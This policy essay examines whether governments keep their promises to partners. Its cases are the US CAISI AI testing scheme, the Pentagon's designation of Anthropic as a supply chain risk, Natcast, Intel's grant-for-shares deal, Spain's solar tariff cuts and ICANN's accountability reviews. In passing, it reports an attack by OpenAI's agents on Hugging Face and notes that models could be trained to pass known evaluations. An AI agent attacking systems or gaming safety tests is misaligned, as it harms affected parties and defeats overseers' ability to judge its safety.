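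Excluding everyone who has worked in industry would go too far the other way. Burns lost his post over his work for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon, while Christiano, who came from OpenAI, kept his. Other developers might welcome a director with no ties to a rival. But if past employment counts against experts only when the White House is in a dispute with their former employer, developers will reasonably wonder whether the remaining evaluators are free to report what they find. A published rule that applied to every company, such as a two-year bar on new recruits reviewing a former employer's models, would give developers more assurance and still let CAISI hire the people it needs.

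## What happens when a government goes back on its word?

The company or investor that relied on the promise usually loses money within weeks, but the government may not pay for years, if ever. After President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI models in February 2026, more than a hundred of the company's business customers contacted it with worries within a month. Spain began cutting promised payments to existing solar plants in 2010 and was still resisting arbitration awards in 2025. The best evidence that such reversals deter other companies comes from European renewable energy, where one study found that they cut solar investment by almost half. In AI the evidence is anecdotal, and Anthropic itself kept working with government testers and signed the White House Accord.

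### Three ways to let a partner down

A government breaks a promise when it does something it agreed not to do. Using a power it had kept is a lawful change of policy, even if its partner had hoped it never would. A partner can also suffer when one agency puts pressure on it, even though the agency that made the agreement keeps to the terms.

A company's remedy depends on how the government went back on its word, even when the harm is the same. The company can sometimes sue over a breach of contract, but it can usually only lobby against a change of policy. If another agency is pressuring the company, it needs a court or a senior official who can restrain that agency.

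### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

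Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

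Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two statutes.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, arguing that the military would have to rely on a "black box" that a hostile company controlled and might alter. He later said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. If so, his concern is understandable, since few commanders would want to ask a supplier's permission during an operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argued that a court ruling against the Pentagon had given too little weight to this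 kind of uncertainty (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

But the memo also counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" dealings with the press as a reason for distrust. Anthropic complained that the government was punishing it for speaking out and warned that the designation would set a dangerous precedent for "any American company that negotiates with the government".

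The company challenged each designation in a different court, as the law required, and got opposite results.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or subvert a national security system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a technology product |
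| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found little evidence for the Pentagon's fears. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and officials tested each new model before using it. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Lin blocked the government from carrying out the ban but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

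The judges in Washington applied a broader definition. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design within the meaning of the Act by training it to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). It had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

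The majority's reading matters to other developers because they all train their models to refuse some requests. A government testing programme encourages them to strengthen those refusals, yet the Pentagon could now cite the same safeguards to justify excluding a supplier. It would still have to find that the exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. The judges also relied on Anthropic's unresolved contract dispute, so a developer on good terms with the Pentagon probably faces little risk of exclusion for now.

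The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The Washington ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018, so Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing.

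The dispute spans several categories. The Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude, so doing that was a lawful change of policy. Its demand for new terms resembled hold-up, because it had signed an agreement that included the restrictions and then threatened Anthropic to get them removed. Under Lin's ruling, the attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor was unlawful, but it did not break a promise, because nobody had promised not to make such a designation. From CAISI's point of view, another part of the state had attacked its testing partner, and CAISI had no power to prevent it.

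### Why did Anthropic keep cooperating?

Anthropic kept its testing agreement with CAISI. On 29 September, four days after losing in Washington, it also signed the Accord with the president who had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". A simple version of the repeated game, in which companies stop cooperating once officials break their commitments, would not predict this.

Perhaps the company treated each agency separately. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, and there is no sign that it broke its own agreement. Other agencies also wanted to work with Anthropic. In April the company held what it called productive talks with White House officials about its Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

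But the Commerce Department was also involved in the quarrel. Some of its offices removed Anthropic's products in early March to comply with the president's order. The department's June export controls also led Anthropic to switch off two models for all customers, according to the company's share prospectus (Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026)). Officials later lifted the restrictions. The Accord is even harder to explain by distinguishing between agencies, because the president signed it himself.

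Dependence on the state is another possibility. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. The company depends much more on officials not using their powers against it. It told the San Francisco court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", mostly through companies that work for the military. The June restrictions affected customers with no connection to the government.

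A company in this position has good reason to sign a one-page pledge beside the president, particularly when it is about to sell shares to the public. But fear does not explain everything, because in February Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though doing so risked far more than its government contracts were worth.

The company's interest in safety testing better explains both decisions. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for tasks that it considered unsafe, and it let CAISI test its models for dangers. CAISI's tests can reveal weaknesses before criminals find them, and they support the company's claim to be a careful developer. Its prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that believes this would want outside testing whether or not it trusted the government.

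This probably best explains the CAISI agreement, while dependence helps to explain the Accord. One company's behaviour cannot show which explanation is right, because all three motives would lead it to cooperate. It is also weak evidence of how a less safety-minded developer would react. If such a company took part in testing mainly to gain the government's goodwill, it might see less reason to continue after watching how officials treated Anthropic.

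### Natcast and its $7.4 billion

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside money for American semiconductor factories and research. Congress told the Commerce Department to establish a national research centre that would operate as a public–private consortium. The Biden administration chose Natcast, a new non-profit, to run it. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration signed a long-term agreement with Natcast that covered about $7.4 billion.

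Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, declared the agreement invalid that August and took the money back. He relied on Justice Department advice that the previous administration had created Natcast illegally. The Government Corporation Control Act bars an agency from setting up a corporation to do its work unless a law specifically authorises it. Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists.

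Natcast's supporters reasonably replied that Congress had ordered a public–private consortium and somebody had to set up an organisation to run it. The government answered that permission to create a centre did not include permission to create a corporation. Either argument could persuade a court, but Lutnick acted on his own lawyers' opinion without waiting for a ruling.

Whether this was a breach depends on that legal question. If the first administration lacked the authority to create Natcast, it promised something it could not deliver, and the second was right to stop. If it had the authority, the second administration broke a multi-year funding agreement after seven months. Either way, the decision harmed Natcast, which soon announced that it would lay off most of its staff. The universities and companies that had planned research with Natcast had to find out whether the department would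 continue their projects.

The department kept the research budget but began to spend it differently. In December 2025 it announced up to $150 million for xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chipmaking, in return for a shareholding. This may be a good use of public money, but companies that had joined Natcast's programmes to influence shared research now had to deal with officials who picked investments themselves.

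### Intel's grants become shares

Intel's case is different because the company agreed to the change. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded it up to $7.86 billion to build and expand factories in four states, with payments due as Intel met agreed milestones. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion. It was also due about $3.2 billion under a separate programme to make secure chips for the military.

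On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. The two men met a few days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government 433.3 million new shares, or about 10% of the company, in return for $8.9 billion that it had not yet received from the two awards.

Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get something back for supporting a large company. That is a respectable position, and many economists had criticised the original grants as too generous. Intel also gained from the deal, because it no longer had to meet the factory milestones to receive the rest of the main grant, and the government gave up its right to reclaim money or share in the projects' profits.

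Existing shareholders still gave up a good deal. The new shares were worth about $10.7 billion at $24.80, the closing price on the day of the announcement. If Intel had been certain to receive the $8.9 billion anyway, it had in effect given the government $10.7 billion in shares for money it was already owed. Intel's factories were behind schedule, however, so it might have missed some milestones. Suppose it could expect only half the money under the old terms, or $4.45 billion. Under the new terms it received $8.9 billion but gave up shares worth $10.7 billion, a net cost of $1.8 billion. On that assumption, the change left shareholders about $6.3 billion worse off.

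The CHIPS Act expressly provides for grants and loans but not for buying shares, and lawyers disagreed about whether its broader wording allowed share purchases. Intel was the obvious party to object, but it had signed the agreement, though it warned investors that having the US government as a large shareholder could harm its sales abroad and lead to lawsuits.

This was closer to hold-up than to an open breach, because Intel had started building in reliance on the grants and the government still held most of the money when it asked for new terms. An AI developer that accepts public support in instalments, such as funding or computing power for safety research, would face a similar risk with each change of administration.

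Within weeks Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel. By the end of 2025 Intel's shares traded at about $37, making the government's stake worth around $16 billion, a large paper profit for taxpayers. Intel's other shareholders were also richer than before the deal, though they had to share the gains with the government. It's unclear how much the government's involvement contributed to the rise, since demand for AI chips was raising share prices across much of the industry.

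Evidence of how other chipmakers reacted is limited. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that executives at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, had discussed returning the company's US subsidies if the government asked for shares. Lutnick's department indicated that it would not ask companies that were increasing their US investment, and TSMC kept building in Arizona. The private discussion is only anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that a firm with other sources of finance would rather leave such a programme than accept new terms.

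### Spain's solar tariffs

In 2007 a Spanish government decree offered solar plants up to 44 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price, for 25 years. It also promised that later tariff reviews would not affect plants already operating. A state agency encouraged households to invest with the slogan "the sun can be yours".

The offer was far too attractive. Spain had aimed for about 400 megawatts of solar power by 2010, but investors built more than 2,500 megawatts in 2008 alone. The government was also holding consumers' electricity prices below the cost of supply, and the accumulated shortfall passed €25 billion. The government could have covered this by raising bills or using taxes, but Spain was by then in a severe recession.

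Spain chose to cut what it paid to existing renewable power plants. In 2010 it limited the number of hours for which they could earn the tariff. In 2012 it introduced a 7% tax on electricity generation. In 2013 it abolished the tariff system, and later set payments to give a typical plant a return of about 7.4% a year before tax over its whole life. A plant that had already earned more than this would receive less in future, which is why investors called the change retroactive.

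The government replied that the law had only ever guaranteed a "reasonable return", and that 7.4% was reasonable. Investors answered that they had borrowed on the basis of a specific tariff, and that a plant with large debts could fail on a return that looked adequate on average. Spain's Supreme Court and Constitutional Court accepted the government's argument and treated its action as a lawful change of policy. Of the cases here, this one still comes closest to a plain breach, because the decree had expressly protected existing plants.

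Foreign investors could also take Spain to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, an international agreement that protects energy investments, and they brought about 50 cases. Spain won some, including an early one over the 2010 limits, but lost most of those over the abolition of the tariff. Tribunals awarded investors more than €1.5 billion, including €290.6 million to the American company NextEra in 2019.

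Winning an award did not guarantee payment. Spain challenged the awards, and in 2020 a review committee annulled one for €128 million because an arbitrator had not disclosed his links with an expert witness. The EU's highest court held in 2021 that the treaty did not permit arbitration between an EU investor and an EU state. In March 2025 the European Commission decided that paying another award, for €101 million, would be illegal state aid. Investors have asked courts in Australia, Britain and the United States to enforce awards against Spanish assets. Spanish households that had put their savings into solar panels could not use the treaty.

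Spain also tried to rebuild trust. In 2019 it guaranteed the 7.4% return for older plants until 2031, when it could otherwise have fallen. The offer was useful, but investors who had gone to arbitration could accept it only by giving up their legal claims over the earlier promise and relying on a new one.

### Did the Spanish cuts deter investment?

New solar construction in Spain almost stopped between 2013 and 2018. The cuts cannot explain all of this, because the government had also ended support for new plants in 2012, electricity demand was weak and banks were short of money.

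Sendstad and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments*, compared European countries that had cut subsidies to existing plants with countries that had not. They found that such a cut reduced the rate of investment by about 45% in solar power and 16% in onshore wind. Countries that cut subsidies were often in financial trouble for other reasons, and a statistical comparison can only partly correct for this. Even so, the study is much stronger evidence than any single country's experience.

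Investors who remained also wanted higher returns. Noothout and colleagues (2016), in a study for the European Commission based partly on interviews with investors, put the cost of capital for onshore wind in 2014 at about 4% in Germany and 10% in Spain. A project that borrows €100 million and repays it evenly over 25 years pays €6.4 million a year at 4% and €11 million at 10%. Spain's financial troubles explain part of this gap, but its government was borrowing at only about 1.5 percentage points more than Germany's that year. Much of the rest probably reflects the sector's risks, including the possibility of further cuts.

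Investment did return to Spain, which added roughly 4,000 megawatts of solar power in 2019 and has since been one of Europe's largest markets. By then, solar panels were so cheap that developers could make money without a subsidy, so they no longer had to trust a government promise to pay one. Falling costs may not free AI developers from relying on promises in the same way. Even if testing becomes cheap, a company that shows officials how to defeat its safeguards still needs them to keep the information secret.

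### Who pays, and do other companies take notice?

In Anthropic's case, the harm quickly spread to companies outside the dispute. One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its nonmilitary work for the US Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court about terminated contracts and about members that had to redesign products containing Claude. After the September ruling, contractors that rely on Claude again face legal risk and disruption, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

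The worst of the threatened losses did not occur, mainly because Lin suspended the ban within a month. Amodei (2026) had assured customers in March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. The company went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion. The next day Michael repeated on television that it was a supply chain risk, and its shares fell about 10% before trading opened, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they had already dropped sharply from their peak the day before, so he can't be blamed for the whole fall.

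The break also did the government some harm, because replacing Claude takes time and money. Hegseth had told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the military kept using it in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the department had another supplier.

The officials responsible seldom pay anything themselves. The ministers who cut Spain's tariffs had left office long before most of the awards, and taxpayers will fund any payment. The American thrifts in *Winstar* waited seven years just for a ruling that the government was liable. Compensation that comes this late does little to discourage later ministers from breaking commitments.

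Other AI developers have not visibly stopped cooperating with the government. Three more signed testing agreements with CAISI two months after the designation. They may have seen Anthropic's trouble as a dispute over military contracts that had no bearing on safety tests. They may also have concluded that being on bad terms with the administration was dangerous. In that case, the breach made companies more willing to sign agreements, even though it gave them less reason to trust those agreements.

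The effect on candour could be more serious than the effect on participation. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies told the San Francisco court that the government's actions would discourage open debate about the technology's risks. Michael, whose memo treated Anthropic's public criticism as a security risk, is now also in charge of the planned system for reporting AI incidents, so a developer might reasonably limit what it reports. So far, no one has shown that this is happening. To test it, a researcher would have to compare what companies told officials before and after February 2026, but neither the companies nor the government publishes those reports.

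## How can the public tell whether the state is keeping its side?

The public mostly can't tell whether the US government is keeping its side of the American testing scheme. The White House has shown its August 2026 framework to a few AI companies, but in October, after a campaign group sued, it refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Governments can publish a good deal about a secret programme without giving away its secrets, as the United States did in 2017 with its process for handling software flaws. The 2009 agreement between the US Commerce Department and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, is a useful precedent for regular public review. The reviews held under that agreement improved ICANN but hardly looked at the government's side.

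### How a bargain can leave out the public

A developer may trust a government's promise because it expects lenient treatment. Companies want leniency, confidentiality and a quick answer, all of which can hide a regulator's failure. If officials agree not to punish a company for a failed safeguard and to keep its report secret, the people at risk from its model won't know that the safeguard failed or that officials chose not to punish the company.

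Both sides can keep their commitments and still leave outsiders worse off. Suppose another week of testing would cost a developer $10 million but spare outsiders an expected $50 million of harm. The developer wants to release its model and the agency wants to meet its 30-day deadline, so they skip the extra week without breaking any promise.

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. Companies also have more reason to lobby than the public does. If a rule would cost five developers $20 million each and benefit 100 million people by $3 each, its benefits exceed its costs, but each developer can justify hiring lobbyists and hardly anyone will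 write to Congress over $3. This can affect even honest officials, because they hear mostly from companies and depend on them for information.

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite pointed out that conditions that help regulators and companies cooperate, such as repeated dealings and official discretion, also encourage capture. A civil servant who works with the same developers for years may become a more reliable partner for them but protect the public less well. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the same power to sue. For AI, the group would need people with security clearances, and it might also grow close to the companies it was watching.

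The American scheme began with much less public involvement than that. In May 2026, Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House's New Approach to AI Oversight* objected that a proposed working group on oversight reportedly included only government and industry. The Super Intelligence Force is due to consult public-interest groups, according to Crowell & Moring, but those groups can say little about terms they haven't read.

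Secrecy does not prove capture. Daniel Carpenter, whose work on drug reviews is discussed above, has argued that anyone alleging capture should show that the industry sought a change and that policy then moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 hardly looks lenient. But outsiders who can't see the criteria can't judge a restriction any better than an approval. A libertarian commentary from the Cato Institute, which appears in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, warned that people could attribute an approval to cronyism and that the June restrictions on Anthropic's models raised similar questions.

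### The unpublished framework

The June 2026 order is public, but the detailed framework under it is not. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported on 4 August that only participating companies would get the details. These companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an article on the AI Now Institute's website.

The June order directed agencies to design the framework with developers, but it is unclear how much these companies contributed. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that those three and Meta had not seen the details before the August briefing. Both accounts could be accurate if the final version differed from the draft.

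The government has some good reasons for secrecy. The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified, and a developer that knew exactly what evaluators looked for could train a model to pass. A list of trusted partners could also reveal a developer's customers. But these reasons don't obviously extend to the whole framework. In August a White House official said that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast" it to everyone.

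On 9 September, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led 28 organisations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, in asking the president to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might need to withhold parts for security or confidentiality, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies entrench their position. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Small developers therefore have to decide whether a voluntary scheme suits them without knowing its terms.

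Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks for the framework's text, participants, terms and criteria for access, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

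The Office of the National Cyber Director sent the refusal on 30 October with an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, describes 60 pages of records:

| Withheld | Pages | The government's grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, the 2015 cyber-sharing law, and privileged deliberations or advice |
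| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileged deliberations or advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the 2015 law and confidential business information |

The index reveals a little about how the scheme works. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. It seems that developers proposed customers and officials told them which ones could have early access. The messages began on 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework.

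Some grounds for withholding look stronger than others. The developers' customer lists are plainly commercial information, but the criteria for approving a customer are not. The national security exemption covers only classified information, so using it here is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August. Officials may have classified some or all of the framework since then, which US rules sometimes allow even after a request for the information.

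The claim of privilege may also be hard to defend. The privilege covers communications inside the government, and in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath* (2001) the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers from outside parties pursuing their own interests. If officials gave companies the same seven pages, they will have to explain why those pages are still internal. The Court also held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that agencies cannot use the privilege to hide the rules they actually apply, though the government could reply that a voluntary framework is not a rule.

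None of the 30 records had been released by early November, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims. The cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has since lost his job, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. His successor, Kirsten Davies, could take a different view.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why, AP reported. AP contrasted this with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars and publishes the data.

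### What a government could publish safely

American agencies already publish the rules of another sensitive cyber programme. When they discover a flaw in widely used software, they decide whether to tell its maker, who can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government kept these rules secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained a redacted copy in 2015. In November 2017 the first Trump administration published a charter that named the agencies involved, their criteria and the procedure when they disagreed. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but it still doesn't reveal which flaws it is keeping.

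An AI testing agency could do much the same.

| What to publish | What people could learn | What could stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of each side | Whether officials have promised leniency | Test methods and thresholds |
| Number of reviews | How much developers use the scheme | Names of unreleased models |
| Time taken | Whether developers get an answer by day 30 | Which developer waited longest |
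| Complaints and their outcomes | Whether participants think officials kept to the terms | Who complained |
| Breaches | Whether officials leaked or misused information | The information itself |
| Changes after findings | Whether testing makes models safer | A weakness that nobody has fixed yet |

The last row would reveal the most about regulatory capture. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations doesn't show whether any developer changed anything as a result. If the agency reported that 12 evaluations had found serious problems and that developers had fixed the problems in nine cases before release, the public could ask about the other three.

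Figures can also mislead. An AI agency that published only its average review time would have an incentive to rush, much as the FDA's reviewers did. If it also published how many changes followed its reviews, a fast but careless review would be easier to spot, although officials could pad the number with trivial fixes.

With so few developers, even totals could identify a company. If only one developer released a model in a given month, its rivals would know whose review took 29 days. The agency could report every six months, leave out unreleased models and give ranges instead of exact numbers. US law already lets technology companies use ranges when they report how many national security demands for data they have received.

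Prompt disclosure is possible even after an embarrassing failure. Protect Democracy noted that OpenAI published a 37-page technical report about six weeks after its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that independent investigators released their own analysis the same day. OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons for caution but, unlike the state, did not have to protect classified tests.

### What the ICANN agreement did

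ICANN is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's system of names, so that an address leads to the same website wherever someone types it. The US government helped set it up in 1998 and then supervised it through a series of agreements, an arrangement other governments resented. In September 2009 the Commerce Department and ICANN replaced the last agreement with a short public document, the Affirmation of Commitments.

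| ICANN's side | The Commerce Department's side |
|---|---|
| Explain its decisions and how public comments affected them | Support a system led by the private sector and open to all interested groups |
| Publish a yearly progress report | Keep taking part in ICANN's committee of governments |
| Remain a non-profit with its headquarters in the United States | Support internet names in other scripts, once ICANN had dealt with the security problems |
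| Undergo periodic reviews and act on the recommendations within six months | Take part in the accountability reviews |

Either side could leave with 120 days' notice, and the department's duties depended on available funds, much like the June 2026 order.

At least every three years, review teams were to examine ICANN's accountability, its work on security, and its policy on WHOIS, the public directory of who owns each internet name. Another review would cover competition once ICANN had introduced new domain endings alongside .com and .org. The accountability team included volunteers from the groups that use or run the system, independent experts and a senior Commerce Department official. The teams had to publish drafts for comment.

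The first accountability team finished on time, in December 2010, and made 27 recommendations. ICANN's board acted on them the following June, within the six-month limit. ICANN began to publish fuller reasons for its decisions and set up a public register to track advice from governments. In 2012 the WHOIS team reported that it could not find a clear statement of ICANN's policy and recommended that ICANN write one. These changes were useful but mostly procedural.

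The reviews did not prevent conflicts of interest. The chairs of ICANN's board and of its committee of governments chose the first accountability team, so ICANN's chair helped pick the people who would review ICANN. In June 2011 the chair, Peter Dengate Thrush, voted to let companies apply for hundreds of new domain endings. His term ended days later, and within weeks he joined a company that planned to apply. ICANN had no rule against this. In December it barred board members who approve an application from working for the applicant for the next 12 months.

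Unfinished recommendations also piled up, and ICANN evidently found it easier to publish a response within six months than to finish the work. In 2013, the second accountability team reviewed how ICANN had carried out the earlier recommendations and found gaps. In 2021, a later security team concluded that ICANN had only partly carried out most of the 28 security recommendations from 2012, although ICANN considered them complete.

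The review teams did not evaluate the Commerce Department, but one episode tested its commitment to a system led by the private sector. In March 2011 ICANN approved .xxx, a domain ending for pornography, against the advice of several governments. The department still had to approve changes to the master list of domain endings, so it could have blocked the decision. It publicly criticised ICANN but let .xxx go ahead because it thought overruling ICANN would damage the system. Outsiders could see that the department had kept its promise because ICANN's decision, the objections and the master list were all public.

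The United States announced in 2014 that it would give up its remaining supervisory role, and did so on 1 October 2016. By then, ICANN had written the periodic reviews into its bylaws, generally requiring them at least every five years. The bylaws also gave a group representing businesses, users, technical bodies and governments the power to reject ICANN's budget, remove directors and take disputes to binding arbitration. Outsiders could now enforce ICANN's duties, whereas the Affirmation had relied on each side's willingness to stay. ICANN and the Commerce Department formally ended the Affirmation in January 2017.

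An AI testing agreement could copy ICANN's published duties, deadlines and review teams. But its teams would have to examine the agency as well as the developers, and neither side should choose the members alone. Some members would need access to classified material, which ICANN's volunteers seldom needed.

### Who can make the government answer?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses political scientist Mark Bovens's three conditions for accountability: people can see what an official did, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Rost rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as strong by this standard, partly because the agency publishes summaries of its decisions and its advisory committees meet in public. The rating is one researcher's judgement, but the conditions are useful for comparing the checks available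 in the United States.

| Check | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Documents and witnesses, including classified material | Testimony and records by subpoena; Congress can also cut funding or change the law |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, including many classified ones | Access to records, sometimes through a lawsuit; it can only recommend changes |
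| Court in a freedom-of-information case | The disputed records, which a judge can read in private | Release of records that the agency has wrongly withheld |
| Independent scorecard | What governments and companies publish or volunteer | Nothing |

Congress has the most power but may not want to use it against a president of the majority's party. That changes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. They have already accused the administration of being slow to explain recent computer outages and of sometimes deferring too much to technology companies, according to the Hindustan Times. The White House may still resist subpoenas by claiming executive privilege. A committee can learn a great deal in closed session without telling the public, so Congress would also have to require published reports.

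GAO is better suited to checking review times or how officials handle secrets, because its auditors can compare an agency's figures with the underlying records. But it can struggle to get information from the White House. In 2001 a task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney met privately with energy companies while preparing a national energy policy. GAO asked whom the task force had met and sued when the White House refused to say. A federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, ruling that the head of GAO lacked standing, and GAO did not appeal.

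Congress strengthened GAO's right to sue for records in 2017, but the president can still prevent a lawsuit by certifying that the records are privileged and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work. The administration has already claimed privilege over the AI framework. Moving CAISI's senior officials to the White House could therefore make some of their work harder for GAO to audit.

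Courts can make the government hand over documents even if Congress has no interest in them. An agency must release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado has explained. The administration says it cannot separate any part of its 60 pages, and a judge could read them to check. But courts are slow. Protect Democracy (2026) asked for the records by 30 September, and a month later it had only an index. A judge in such a case also cannot order an agency to compile figures it has never kept, or decide whether officials honoured their promises to a developer.

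The plan for the ICANN transfer was published, so opponents could argue about it. They tried three of these checks, but none stopped the transfer. Congress barred the Commerce Department from spending money on it until the end of September 2016, and a late attempt to extend the ban failed. GAO advised that the transfer was unlikely to give away government property. Four states sued, but on 30 September a judge refused to stop the transfer.

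Independent groups can produce scorecards without anyone's permission. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute, studied two sets of voluntary AI pledges by collecting public information and writing to companies such as Amazon to ask about their progress.

A similar scorecard for the government's side of the June 2026 order would be short. If officials are right, they met the deadline for the framework. Press reports conflict on how much agencies worked with developers to design it. Nobody outside the scheme can tell whether officials have protected the models in the six ways the order lists, or how quickly they tell a developer that its model is covered. A fair scorecard would mark these promises as unknown rather than broken, since officials may have kept them. It would still list them, because leaving them out would make the government's record look better than anyone can show it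 to be.
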